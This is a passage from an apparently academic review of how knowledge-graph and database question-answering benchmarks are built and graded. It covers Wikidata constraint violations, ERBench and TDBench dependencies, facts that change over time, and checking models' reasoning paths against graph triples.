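A grader that requires an exact match can mark a correct answer wrong, even when the question and stored answer are both good. One WebQSP question asks what the Australian dollar is called, and the only stored answer is "AUD", so an exact comparison rejects "Australian dollar". On a newer dataset that Zhang and colleagues built, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 47.4% to 57.0% when a language model graded the answers and could accept equivalent ones. Graders for both graph and database benchmarks need to accept different names for the same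 thing.

### How often Wikidata breaks its own rules

*A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) examined the reliability of the stored facts themselves. It tested five types of constraint across the whole graph, which then held about 1.15 billion statements. Wikidata's editors mark some constraints as mandatory and others as suggestions, and the rest have "normal" status. The table gives the share of statements that violated each type of constraint.

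| Constraint | Requirement | Mandatory | Normal | Suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | The subject belongs to a permitted class | under 0.1% | 0.76% | 20.29% |
| Value type | The object belongs to a permitted class | under 0.1% | 0.65% | 1.09% |
| Item requires statement | The subject also has some other property | under 0.1% | 0.82% | 8.01% |
| Inverse | The object links back through an opposite property | 1.99% | 2.79% | 4.55% |
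| Symmetric | The object links back through the same property | 0.56% | 1.25% | 6.55% |

Most of the data falls under normal constraints, where fewer than 3% of statements broke a rule of any one type. By comparison, 43% of questions failed the audit. The two figures measure different things and mostly concern different graphs, but the gap makes it less likely that badly typed facts are the main cause of bad questions.

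A statement that violates a Wikidata constraint isn't always wrong. For example, the constraint on the property "towards" requires the subject to be a transport stop. When Shenoy and colleagues checked, all 64 statements with this property violated the constraint. In 28 of them, the subject was a vein and the property gave the direction in which its blood flows. Those statements were reasonable, and the constraint needed changing.

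Violations are still a useful warning. Among statements covered by a mandatory type constraint, 33% of those that editors had permanently deleted violated it, compared with under 0.1% of those that remained. The other two-thirds of the deleted statements had passed the type check. Some were probably duplicates or restatements of the same fact, but others may have been false in ways that a type rule can't detect.

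Wikidata has since grown to more than 120 million entities, and newer studies still find problems. Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, found classification errors and overly general subclass links, which they attributed partly to a loose editorial policy. Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, looked for things in two classes that should share no members. They traced many contradictions to particular "culprit" statements, so one mistake high in the hierarchy can affect many entities below it.

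Wikidata editors also don't always follow the rules for qualifiers, which are properties that add detail to a statement, such as the date when someone took office. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) counts 1,357 properties that work properly as qualifiers in a January 2025 copy of the graph, and another 881 that appear as qualifiers against Wikidata's rules. A question writer who needs a date or a place from a qualifier therefore can't assume that editors have recorded it in a standard way.

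None of these checks measures how many facts are true. In *Is SHACL Suitable for Data Quality Assessment?*, Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2025) tried to express 69 measures of data quality in the core version of SHACL, the constraint language for RDF graphs. Of the five measures that concern whether the data accurately describes the world, they could express two in part and three not at all. For example, a SHACL rule can compare values with a list of permitted ones, but somebody has to supply a correct list.

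Constraints on a table have the same limit. A rule that directors must have been born after 1850 would reject 1758 as Chris Columbus's birth year but accept 1985, which is also wrong. Someone has to compare the entry with another source to find that error.

Comparing stored facts with another source can also give unclear results. InfoSeek, a set of questions about pictures, takes its answers from Wikidata but gives models Wikipedia articles as evidence. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) mentions a McLaren car whose weight is stored as 1,302 kg but given as 1,301 kg in the article. Neither number breaks a sensible constraint. At least one is slightly off or rounded differently, but the comparison doesn't show which one a grader should accept.

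### Using a query to check the answer

Zhang and colleagues responded to their audit by building KGQAGen, a program that generates questions from Wikidata and checks each answer with a SPARQL query. It starts with an entity from Wikipedia's list of "vital articles" and retrieves around 15 of its neighbours in the graph. GPT-4.1 then decides whether these facts can support an unambiguous question with at least two hops. If they can't, GPT-4.1 picks entities and the program adds 10 to 15 neighbours of each. This repeats until GPT-4.1 judges the facts sufficient.

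GPT-4.1 then writes a question, its answers, the supporting triples and a query. According to the triples in one example, Johann Martin Schleyer was nominated for the Nobel Peace Prize and founded the International Volapük Academy. The question is which nominee founded the academy. The query retrieves everyone who meets both conditions, and the program compares the results with the proposed answer, Schleyer.

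If they don't match, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, can revise the query up to three times. If the last attempt fails, the program discards the question. From 16,000 starting entities, the program produced 15,451 questions and kept 10,787 (about 70%). The researchers then inspected 300 of the kept questions using the same procedure as in their audit and found 289 (96.3%) correct.

That is far better than any of the older sets except FreebaseQA, and it required no relational schema. It is also close to the result for *IRB*, whose questions came from small graphs too. However, the comparison with the older sets is somewhat generous, because the researchers judged their own work and the questions came from a recent copy of Wikidata, so few answers had gone out of date.

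Human inspectors also make mistakes. One of the 11 questions they rejected asks which owner of the Shroud of Turin was a dynastic house. The stored answers correctly include the House of Savoy, but they also include two individuals and "pope". The inspectors were right to reject the question, but their explanation wrongly describes the House of Savoy as an individual.

A successful query shows that the graph contains facts matching the query. This leaves two ways for a question to be wrong: the facts may be false, or the query may not mean the same as the question. The 11 rejected questions include both:

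- Two gave away their own answers. One asked for a type of settlement with the same meaning as the English word "city", and the answer was "city".
- Six relied on relationships that didn't exist or didn't make sense. One named a Costa Rican politician as the architect of the national stadium.
- One listed a single mathematician although several fitted the description.
- Two came from errors or gaps in Wikidata. In one case, the graph listed "flow measurement" as a company's product, although it is a task.

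Only two of the 11 defects clearly came from the graph. The sample is small, but like the audit, it suggests that a builder who moved the same facts into a well-designed database would still have to fix most of the bad questions.

The program's check may also have been looser than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues say in their description of the method that the query's results must equal the proposed answers, but in their analysis of the defects they say that any overlap was enough. The difference matters when the list of proposed answers is incomplete. If the proposed answer is one mathematician and the query returns that person and four others, a test for overlap accepts the question, while a test for equality rejects it.

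The repair step could introduce further errors, because GPT-4o-mini is instructed to make the query return results. It can do this by correcting a wrong identifier, but also by removing a condition that is still in the question. A stricter program would check the repaired query against the question again.

A database builder can run the same check in SQL. A program that generates questions from a join, as ERBench's does, has already retrieved the answer with a query. Like a SPARQL query, the join shows that the answer matches the stored data.

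### False rows that satisfy every constraint

Suppose a clerk swaps the directors of the first and third Harry Potter films, so that the table credits Alfonso Cuarón with *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and Chris Columbus with *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. Both rows are false, but the data still satisfies the functional dependency, because each film has one director, and the foreign key, because both names appear in the Director table. A program would generate questions from these rows and mark correct answers wrong.

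Oh and colleagues acknowledge that scores may depend on how accurate the database is, and they leave it to the database's owner to ensure that the constraints are valid. The paper should discuss the constraints more, because a false constraint can produce a bad question even when every row is true.

ERBench's basic film questions assume that

released year, star, director → title

John Cazale is a counterexample, because he appeared in two films that Francis Ford Coppola directed in 1974, *The Conversation* and *The Godfather Part II*. In a database with complete casts, the software would find two titles for the same year, star and director, and report a violation.

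But ERBench's table has room for only four main stars per film, and *The Godfather Part II* has at least four actors more prominent than Cazale: Al Pacino, Robert De Niro, Robert Duvall and Diane Keaton. A table like this could therefore list Cazale only under *The Conversation*, and it would then satisfy the dependency because it leaves out part of the cast.

From that row, the program would ask whether there is a 1974 film with Cazale that Coppola directed, and would require the explanation to name *The Conversation*. A model that answers yes and names *The Godfather Part II* is also right, but it would get credit only for its answer and not for its explanation. This would wrongly lower its rationale accuracy, the measure that ERBench's constraints are meant to support. A graph that listed the same four actors per film would have the same problem, while a graph with full casts would show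 that both films fit the question.

One of ERBench's published sample questions has a similar flaw. It asks which of these statements about the footballer Eden Hazard is false:

- He played for Real Madrid in 2019.
- His shirt number was 10 in 2019.
- He was born in Belgium.
- He played in Spain's top division during 2019.

The intended answer must be the shirt number, because the other three statements are true. But Hazard also played for Chelsea in the first half of 2019 and wore number 10 there, so all four statements are true and the question has no correct answer. In the table, a player's name determined a single club and number because the data came from one edition of a video game, *FIFA 20*, which lists each player at one club.

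A dependency may hold in the table that supplies the questions only because the table is missing entries. A builder can check for this by testing the dependency against a fuller source, such as IMDb's complete cast lists, before using it.

### What missing facts do to a question

Missing facts cause the most errors in questions that depend on something being false or on a list being complete. They cause fewer errors in questions about whether something exists. If a table contains *Titanic*, then a 1997 film with Leonardo DiCaprio and James Cameron exists, no matter how many other films are missing. ERBench's negated questions rely on the same row, so they are just as safe from missing facts. Relying on a stored row is a strength of the design, and a program could do the same with a fact stored in a graph.

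Generating false statements is riskier than generating true ones, because the program may label a true statement false if the graph is missing a fact. For example, Zheng and colleagues' filter would keep Harvard out of the false answers to a question about where Barack Obama studied only if the graph records that he went there.

Making false answers more plausible also makes it more likely that one of them is a correct answer missing from the data. Suppose the data doesn't record that a person attended Harvard. If the program picks a false answer at random from 1,000 universities, it has a 0.1% chance of picking Harvard. If it picks from 20 famous American ones to make the question harder, the chance is 5%. Builders therefore have to balance the difficulty of the question against the risk of a wrong label, and they need fuller data if they want plausible alternatives.

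A true functional dependency removes the risk of presenting a true answer as false, because every birthplace other than the correct one must be false. ERBench's multiple-choice questions assume that a film's title and year determine its country of origin, but this dependency is false for some films. *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, for example, was a British and American production. If the table records only the United States, the program could offer the United Kingdom as the false option, even though it is true.

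Questions whose answer is that no such film exists are harder still, because the store must be complete for every film that might qualify. Oh and colleagues avoid them in the graded questions but use them in the worked examples they give models before some tests. Four of the eight film examples have an altered year and an answer stating that no film fits. These seem safe because people chose well-known directors and actors, but the same method would be risky if a program applied it to thousands of rows.

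One of the music examples states that no artist sang "You Can't Hurry Love" in 1976, and adds that the Supremes sang it in 1966. A table with one row for the song can't support that claim, because other artists may have recorded it in other years. If a program had changed the year to 1982 instead, the answer would have been wrong, because Phil Collins released a version that year.

The negative answer is more secure in a football example. The question is whether a Brazilian wore number 10 for Vissel Kobe in 2019, and the answer is no because Lukas Podolski, a German, wore it. If a club gives each number to only one player during the year, finding Podolski rules out a Brazilian, so the program doesn't need a complete list of the world's footballers. A graph with an equivalent rule would justify the answer too.

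When a question has several answers, a fact missing from the store can make a complete list score lower than an incomplete one. Suppose a question has four correct answers but the store has only three. A model that gives all four has a precision of 75%, because the grader accepts three of its four answers, and a recall of 100%, because it has found everything on the stored list. Its F1 score is about 86%, while a model that gives only the three stored answers scores 100%.

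The problem is worse if the model has to name just one example. Zhang and colleagues found a *Dynamic-KGQA* question that asks for an American actress known for a notable film in which she also starred. The only accepted answer is Lindsay Lohan, though the description also fits Barbra Streisand, Angelina Jolie and many others. A longer list of accepted answers would help slightly, but solving the problem requires a question that fits only one person, which is easier to write when the builder knows which combinations of details are unique.

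Missing facts also affect systems that search a graph while answering. *MissDiag* (2026) recommends considering separately what kind of fact is missing, how severe the gap is, how the system responds and which score is used, because a single drop in accuracy can result from quite different failures.

Constraints can reveal some missing facts. In the 2021 study, the three Wikidata constraint types that require another property or a link back produced about 4.9 million violations. Each violation may indicate a missing triple, but Shenoy and colleagues caution that the original triple may be wrong instead. In a database, a rule that every film must have a director will expose an empty director field, but not a film that nobody entered.

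## Facts that change over time

A fact can be true when someone stores it and false a few years later. For example, the triple (Brazil, president, Michel Temer) was true from August 2016 until 1 January 2019. A table with one row per country has the same problem, and it also loses the old president's name when someone enters the new one. If the table keeps a row for every president, the dependency (country, role) → name fails, because Brazil's rows have the same country and role but different names. Graphs and databases therefore both need a way to record when a fact holds, and rules that account for those dates.

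### How graphs record a term of office

Wikidata stores the dates when a statement was true as qualifiers. It lists Cristiano Ronaldo's clubs as Real Madrid from 2009 to 2018, Juventus from 2018 to 2021, Manchester United from 2021 to 2022 and Al-Nassr from 2023. According to Wikidata's help pages, editors should give the most current value a "preferred" rank and leave past values at the normal rank, so a program can find the current value without comparing dates.

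Another help page, *Help:Property constraints portal/Required qualifiers*, gives the rule that every "head of state" statement should have a start time. This helps a question writer, who still can't use the rule to tell whether an editor forgot to enter an end time, because a president still in office doesn't have one either.

DBpedia has separate entities for some periods in office, such as "Kathy_Greenlee__Tenure__1". A program that treats these as ordinary entities may generate strange questions about them. Liu and colleagues removed these entities and their triples for simplicity, and acknowledge that their test doesn't cover relations that change over time. Sun and colleagues dropped changing attributes. They excluded films and academic papers from after 2020 and books from after 2015, because newer items hadn't had time to collect votes or citations. The cut-offs also avoided questions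 about recent events. These decisions made the questions cleaner, but neither test can show whether a model knows that a fact has changed.

TempLAMA, a set of facts from 2010 to 2020, uses the dates in Wikidata's qualifiers to list the correct values for each year. *StaleBench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems retrieve outdated facts from their memory, starts from TempLAMA's 5,839 combinations of a subject and a relation. Only 900 of them (15%) had exactly one value in each year, and the builders kept the 892 whose value changed at least once.

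Despite the low percentage, the rest of the data may still be correct. A footballer who moves in July has two clubs that year, and a politician can hold several positions at once. More precise dates would separate the footballer's clubs but not the politician's simultaneous positions.

### A dependency that holds at any one time

Kim and colleagues designed TDBench to generate questions about changing facts from temporal databases, in which each row has a start and an end date. A table of leaders might include these rows:

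| country | role | name | start | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | President | Michel Temer | 2016-08-31 | 2019-01-01 |
| Brazil | President | Jair Bolsonaro | 2019-01-01 | 2023-01-01 |

The ordinary dependency fails here, but a temporal functional dependency only compares rows that are valid at the same time. In symbols, for any time t and any two rows r and s that are valid at t, if r[X] = s[X] then r[Y] = s[Y]. For leaders, the rule is

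country, role → name, at any one time

Brazil can then have many presidents, but only one at a time. Both rows include 1 January 2019, so the rule also needs a convention for handover days, such as not counting the last day of a term.

As with ERBench, someone has to decide whether the rule is true. It fails for San Marino, which always has two heads of state. Another TDBench rule allows each athlete only one team per sport at a time, but in 2023 Ronaldo played for both Al-Nassr and Portugal. If the table includes both teams, a query returns both, so a question meant to have one answer has two. Kim and colleagues warn that a false dependency can do more damage in multi-hop questions, and they provide code for checking the rules against the data first.

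### Thirteen ways to ask about time

The program takes the country and role from a row, asks for the name, and adds a condition about time. To generate this condition, it compares the term of office with a randomly chosen interval. According to a scheme that the computer scientist James Allen published in 1983, there are exactly 13 ways in which two intervals can be related:

| Relation | The term of office | Date the model must give |
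|---|---|---|
| before | ends before the interval starts | end |
| after | starts after the interval ends | start |
| meets | ends exactly when the interval starts | end |
| met by | starts exactly when the interval ends | start |
| overlaps | starts before the interval and ends during it | both |
| overlapped by | starts during the interval and ends after it | both |
| starts | starts with the interval and ends sooner | both |
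| started by | starts with the interval and ends later | start |
| finishes | starts later and ends with the interval | both |
| finished by | starts sooner and ends with the interval | end |
| during | starts later and ends sooner | both |
| contains | starts sooner and ends later | both |
| equals | starts and ends with the interval | both |

Earlier tests that relied on templates covered between one and six of these relations, according to Kim and colleagues.

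Suppose the program chooses "meets" and the interval from 1 January to 1 May 2019. It writes a query in SQL with three parts:

1. `SELECT name, end FROM Leader` requests a name and an end date from the table.
2. `WHERE country = 'Brazil' AND role = 'President'` limits the search to Brazil's presidents.
3. `AND date(end) = date('2019-05-01', '-4 month')` keeps only a term that ended four months before 1 May.

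The query returns Michel Temer and 2019-01-01, because 1 January is four months before 1 May. GPT-4o then translates the query into a question about the Brazilian president whose term ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019. To get full credit, a model has to name Temer and give the date his term ended.

Kim and colleagues compared 130 generated questions with their queries and found that 91.5% were accurate translations. The most common mistake was a fairly harmless rewording, such as changing "prime minister of Japan" to "Japanese prime minister". Other mistakes matter more, such as changing "November 1st" to "November", which could give a question a second correct answer. Miscalculated dates affected fewer than 1% of questions.

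One of the paper's examples has a more serious error. The question is which emperor of Japan had a reign that began before October 2019 and ended after 26 August 2024, and the answer given is Akihito. But the example also gives 1 May 2019 as the end of his reign, so the query could not have returned him. The error may be in the paper rather than in the benchmark.

Because the intervals are random, some questions have several answers and others have none. One question is which US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. The correct answer is that none did, because Bill Clinton was in office throughout that period. The record of terms has no gaps, so "none" is a reliable answer. These questions were difficult even for models that were given the relevant rows. GPT-4o answered 62.4% of them correctly, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B answered 7.8%.

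### What happens when the dates have to be right

Time accuracy is the share of the required dates that a model gives correctly:

time accuracy = correct dates / required dates

When a question requires both a start and an end date, a model that gets only one right scores 50%. A stricter measure, answer-time accuracy, counts a response only if the answer and every required date are correct. A DeepSeek model checks the dates, because dates can be written in many ways. The researchers reviewed 130 of its decisions and found that 91.1% were right. GPT-4o did better, at 95.5%, but Kim and colleagues didn't want to use a model that was also being tested.

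They tested eight models, all from 2024 or earlier. These are the results, as percentages, for questions about who currently holds a position or which team an athlete currently plays for, based on Wikipedia data from 2 January 2025:

| Model | Answer correct | Answer and date correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9 | 48.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.6 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.7 | 34.1 |
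| Granite 3.1 8B | 49.6 | 26.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4 | 44.5 | 29.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 42.9 | 30.9 |
| Average | 56.9 | 35.2 |

Checking the dates lowers the average by 21.7 percentage points and moves Llama 3.1 ahead of GPT-4o. The drop is even larger for questions about laws on same-sex couples, from 83.5% to 40.7%. Many of these questions are about whether something is legal, so a model can often guess the answer but is unlikely to guess the date as well.

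Kim and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the 21.7 points as hallucinated dates. The prompt asks for a month and year, and a response that leaves them out counts as wrong, so the gap includes omissions as well as false dates. Some of the gap may also come from the judge's errors. Even when a model gives a false date for the start of a president's term, that doesn't show that it guessed the president's name. The correct date can also be debatable, as with Temer, who became acting president in May 2016 and president in August.

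A missing row causes a different problem by making an old answer look current. For a question about who directed the most recent version of *Miracle in Cell No. 7*, the stored answer is Mehmet Ada Öztekin, who directed the 2019 Turkish version. But Hanung Bramantyo directed a 2022 Indonesian version. Requiring a date doesn't help here, because the stored date is for the wrong film.

### Following a chain through time

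TDBench uses temporal joins to write longer questions. A temporal join combines matching rows only if they are valid at the same time, and the combined row is valid only for the period in which they overlap. Joining the Olympic Games to national leaders by country alone would pair the 1988 Seoul Games with every president South Korea has had. A temporal join pairs them only with Roh Tae-woo, who was president at the time.

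The three-hop questions give the number of the Games, such as the 24th Summer Olympics, and ask for the leader of the host country. A model has to identify the Games, then the host country and the date, and finally the leader. Kim and colleagues report how often each model made an error immediately after a correct step:

| Model | Final answer correct | Wrong host or date after the right Games | Wrong leader after the right host and date |
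|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.8% | 38.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 68.2% | 35.1% | 5.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 60.1% | 19.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4 | 57.1% | 10.8% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 48.0% | 26.5% | 24.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 11.1% | 10.3% | 77.8% |

These rates are useful for some models, such as Granite, which usually found the host once it had the right Games but then usually named the wrong leader. They are misleading for others because they leave out errors in identifying the Games. GPT-3.5 has low error rates at both later steps but answered only a third of the questions correctly, so it probably failed most often at identifying the Games. On two-hop questions, which skip that step, it got 66.7% right.

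GPT-4o shows the opposite pattern. If it got the host or date wrong in 26.3% of the cases where it had the right Games, it got both right in at most 73.7% of its responses. Yet it named the right leader in 90.4%, so at least a sixth of its responses reached the right leader despite an earlier mistake. Some of these mistakes could be a wrong month for the Games, since the same person was usually in office a month earlier.

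Giving the models extra text sometimes lowered their scores. GPT-4 got both the answer and the dates right on 67.2% of the two-hop questions, but on only 35.4% after a search program supplied passages from Wikipedia. For a question about the 7th Winter Olympics, held in 1956, the program retrieved a passage about the 1964 Games. With worked examples instead of passages, GPT-4's score rose to 92.4%.

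### Checking dates without a temporal database

TDBench's date check also works on *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024), a benchmark that uses a knowledge graph. *DyKnow* tested 24 models on 130 facts about political leaders, athletes' teams and the heads of organisations. Its program retrieves the current and past answers and their dates from Wikidata when the test runs, so it can distinguish an outdated answer from an irrelevant one. If a model is asked for Ronaldo's current club, "Juventus" is outdated and "Lakers" is irrelevant.

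GPT-4, from 2023, gave correct answers for 80% of the facts, outdated answers for 13% and irrelevant answers for 7%. GPT-2, from 2019, gave correct answers for 26%, outdated answers for 42% and irrelevant answers for 32%. The scores for correct answers are slightly high because Mousavi and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and counted a fact as correct if any of the three answers was. When they averaged the results for the three wordings, GPT-4 scored 77%.

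Kim and colleagues changed DyKnow's prompt so that models also had to give a start date, and left the rest of the benchmark as it was. They then compared its grades with human judgements of 1,000 responses, with at least two people checking each one. The table shows the F1 scores:

| Grade | Original DyKnow | With the date check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Outdated | 0.73 | 0.91 |
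| Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.64 |

Some of this improvement seems to come from the standard of comparison. Kim and colleagues describe the 0.96 as the score for responses with both the right answer and the right date, so the human judges presumably considered dates too. A program that ignores dates will disagree with them more often, so the experiment doesn't show that DyKnow was bad at its original task of grading answers.

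It does show that a builder can check dates without a temporal database. The new prompt included a request for the dates, and Wikidata's qualifiers could supply the correct ones. The question about Brazil could also come from Wikidata, through a SPARQL query for a head of state whose end time was 1 January 2019. The 13 relations only compare pairs of dates, so they work in either format. A program can also test a graph for the rule that only one value holds at a time, as *StaleBench*'s selection of facts shows.

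A database is still somewhat more convenient, because the builder can use a declared dependency to identify which questions should have one answer, and SQL makes the joins easy. But the best argument for TDBench is that it can use data that public graphs don't contain. Hospitals, banks and employers already keep dated records, and Kim and colleagues also generated questions from tables of carbon taxes and fictional medical records. Wikidata seems to be enough for questions about the leaders of large countries.

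### Keeping the answers up to date

The easiest way to stop a question from going out of date is to put a date in it. The answer to "Who was president of Brazil on 1 June 2018?" will always be Michel Temer. ERBench does this by asking about footballers' clubs in 2019. But such questions can't test whether a model knows who is president now, and builders who want to test this have to keep updating the answers.

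DyKnow keeps its answers current by querying Wikidata each time someone runs it. When a country gets a new president, the correct answer changes as soon as an editor updates Wikidata. But a model tested in January may be scored against different answers from one tested in June, so researchers who want to compare the two need to save the answers. Mousavi and colleagues used answers from 18 December 2023 for all their published scores, and had to remove subjects with missing data by hand.

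TDBench can generate new questions whenever someone updates the table. A company that already updates its staff records gets a fresh test with almost no extra work, but researchers who compiled a table from Wikipedia have to collect the data again. For facts from Wikipedia, a database has no advantage over a knowledge graph that volunteers edit every day.

Another approach is to compare copies of a source from different dates and ask about the differences. *WikiFactDiff* (2024) describes 327,000 updates between the January 2021 and February 2023 copies of Wikidata. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) uses a series of copies from February to July 2024 and reports more than 100,000 factual changes a month. *DynaQuest*, by Lin, Li and Ng, compares versions of Wikipedia infoboxes.

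These methods find far more changes than a person could, but data can also change when the world hasn't, such as when an editor corrects a mistake or adds an old fact for the first time. *EvoWiki* (2024) cautions that even newly updated Wikidata entries may contain outdated knowledge, and uses a fact only if Wikidata and Wikipedia agree on it. This check removes some errors but may also remove the newest facts if editors have updated only one of the two sites.

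Sometimes a model is more up to date than the graph. *Using Large Language Models for Knowledge Engineering (LLMKE)* (2023) reports that the models tested named Exor as the parent company of the carmaker Ferrari. That answer matched Wikipedia and Ferrari's own report from 2021, but Wikidata still listed Ferrari N.V. A benchmark that took its answers from Wikidata would have marked the models wrong.

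Updating answers is harder if the source no longer exists. *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less with Few-Shot Sequence-to-Sequence Semantic Parsing* (2023) describes moving WebQSP from Freebase to Wikidata. The builders had to rewrite the queries for the new graph, and they report that the answers to most questions in such datasets had changed over time. Once the queries work, anyone can rerun them to get updated answers, which is a good reason to publish a SPARQL or SQL query with each question.

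*How often do Answers Change?* (2026) introduces a set of questions labelled by how often their answers change and whether that depends on the context. A test builder could use similar labels to decide how often to check each answer, such as weekly for some and once a year for others.

Even when the answer key is current, a model may give an outdated answer although it has learned the new fact. *ViAdminShift* (2026) cites an experiment in which four models scored the previous holder of a position higher than the new one in 4.1% to 10.3% of handovers, although they had learned about both. Adding one line with the date to the prompt put the new holder ahead in 61% to 81% of these cases. A benchmark that asks for the "current" president without giving today's date therefore partly tests which year the model assumes it is. According to *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), models in another test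 often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to write the answer themselves.

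## Why many benchmarks grade only the final answer, and how reasoning can be checked

If a model can pick the right answer from a list but can't write it unaided, a multiple-choice test gives it too much credit. To estimate how much, suppose that a model answers correctly whenever it knows the fact and otherwise picks an option at random. If it knows a share k of the answers and each question has c options, then

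accuracy = k + (1 − k) / c

and therefore

k = (c × accuracy − 1) / (c − 1)

A model that scores 75% on yes-or-no questions may be able to answer only 50% of them without guessing. With four options, the same score would mean that it can answer about 67% without guessing.

In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked recent models the same hard questions with and without four options, which gives a rough test of the formula. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to answer at once, it chose the right option 49.2% of the time, which means it knew 32% of the answers according to the formula. Without the options, 22.9% of its answers exactly matched the stored ones. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit when some of the words match, was 32.2%.

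The formula is less accurate when the model can reason in writing first. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 chose the right option 70.8% of the time, from which the formula estimates that it could answer 61% of the questions without guessing. Without the options, its exact matches rose only to 27.1% and its F1 score to 43.6%. Exact matching rejects some correct answers, and the options probably helped as well, because a model given four political parties can check when each one was founded.

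The formula also assumes that the model isn't biased toward one answer. Llama 2 almost always answered "no" to ERBench's film questions, so its score of 5% on the basic form would give k = −90%, which is impossible.

False facts can also lead to a right answer, as when a model identifies the wrong director but correctly answers that the director was born in the 1950s, because both people were born in that decade. A correction for guessing can't remove this kind of error, so someone has to check the reasoning steps.

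### Why builders stop at the answer

Oh and colleagues attribute the practice of grading only the final answer to the lack of functional dependencies in graphs. There are several other reasons, and most would also apply to a database.

Many graph-based tests, such as the one by Sun and colleagues, are designed to measure recall with short answers, which leave no explanation to grade. Their questions also tend to rest on a single triple. For example, the question of who directed *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* involves no intermediate fact, and the answer itself contains the kind of keyword that ERBench would check for in an explanation.

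Longer questions may have several valid paths. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses the question of who Justin Bieber's brother is. One path goes from Justin to his father, Jeremy, and from Jeremy to another son, Jaxon. If the graph also has a "sibling" link, a second path reaches Jaxon in one step. A program that saved only the longer path would mark down a model that took the shorter one, even though the model reasoned just as well.

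Accepting every path that ends at the right answer doesn't work either. *Reward on Path* warns of "spurious" paths, which reach the answer without reflecting the reasoning that the question requires. Suppose a question asks for the language of the country that contains Corfu. A path from Corfu to a poet born there, then to the poet's native language, may also end at Greek, but it doesn't include the country.

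Missing triples are also a problem, because a grader that can't find a triple for one of the model's steps can't determine whether the step is false or the graph is incomplete. Even when the triple is there, the program has to recognise it in ordinary prose. "He was born there three years later" might correspond to two triples, but the sentence contains no names or dates.

Finally, researchers tend to reuse the measures from earlier work so they can compare results. The survey *LLM Inference Enhanced by External Knowledge* (2025) lists the usual measures for WebQSP, CWQ and MetaQA. They include path accuracy as well as Hits@1, the share of questions for which a system's top answer is correct.

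Some newer systems produce everything needed to check their reasoning, but are graded only on their final answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DTKG*, describe a program that answers questions by building paths through Wikidata and discarding irrelevant links. They grade it on whether the final answer matches the stored one, in wording or in meaning. Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *KG-Guard*, have a model list the triples it used as evidence, but they label an answer as hallucinated only if it isn't among the stored answers. This rule is risky on CWQ, where so many stored answers are wrong.

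### Matching each step to a triple

Nguyen and colleagues did grade the steps, and they used a graph to do it, which makes their work the main counterexample to the claim that this requires a relational database. They took 1,421 questions from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA, all with at least two hops, and tested six models from 2023. Their program works as follows:

1. It shows the model five worked examples, so that the model writes its reasoning as numbered steps followed by an answer.
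2. It converts each step, and each triple in the graph, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It then retrieves the ten triples most similar to the step.
3. It scores each of the ten triples and keeps the best one.
4. It joins the triples it has kept into a path and tests the path.

The score for a triple is

score = (similarity + subject match + object match) / 3

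where the two matches measure how closely the names of the triple's subject and object match words in the step, from 0 to 1. The path has a factual error if the best score for any step is below 0.7. It is incoherent if one triple doesn't start from the entity at which the previous one ended. To pass, a response needs a path with neither fault and a correct final answer.

One of their examples asks for the currency of the country where the Brazilian cruzado was also used. The model wrote that the cruzado was Brazil's currency from 1986 to 1989, then that Brazil was the country that used it, and answered "Brazilian real". The answer and both steps are correct, but the second step repeats the first, and neither connects Brazil to the real. The program rejected this reasoning, which a keyword search for "Brazil" would have accepted.

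The table shows the F1 scores for answers and for reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues calculate these in much the same way as Luo and colleagues, so unanswered questions lower the scores.

| Model | CWQ: answer | CWQ: reasoning | CWQ: gap | GrailQA: answer | GrailQA: reasoning | GrailQA: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.45 | 25.18 | 11.27 | 16.35 | 2.12 | 14.23 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.52 | 19.38 | 13.14 | 13.35 | 1.63 | 11.72 |
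| Qwen 14B | 40.39 | 27.38 | 13.01 | 18.83 | 2.13 | 16.70 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.50 | 15.92 | 28.58 | 18.26 | 0.95 | 17.31 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.80 | 33.98 | 15.82 | 22.05 | 2.88 | 19.17 |
| ChatGPT | 49.85 | 37.13 | 12.72 | 23.69 | 4.17 | 19.52 |

The average gap is 15.76 points on CWQ and 16.44 on GrailQA. Of all the CWQ questions, ChatGPT answered 48.2% correctly, and on 35.9% it gave both a correct answer and reasoning that passed. So about a quarter of its correct answers came with reasoning that failed.

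To check the program's verdicts, two doctoral students examined 100 of ChatGPT's responses to CWQ questions. Compared with their judgements, the program had an F1 score of 89.28% for identifying sound reasoning and 90.80% for identifying unsound reasoning. But the students could see the stored path and were told to mark a step as wrong if its entities or relation were not on that path. Like the program, they would have had to reject a sound explanation that used a different path. The agreement therefore shows that the program applies its rule well, but it is much weaker evidence that the rule separates good reasoning from bad.

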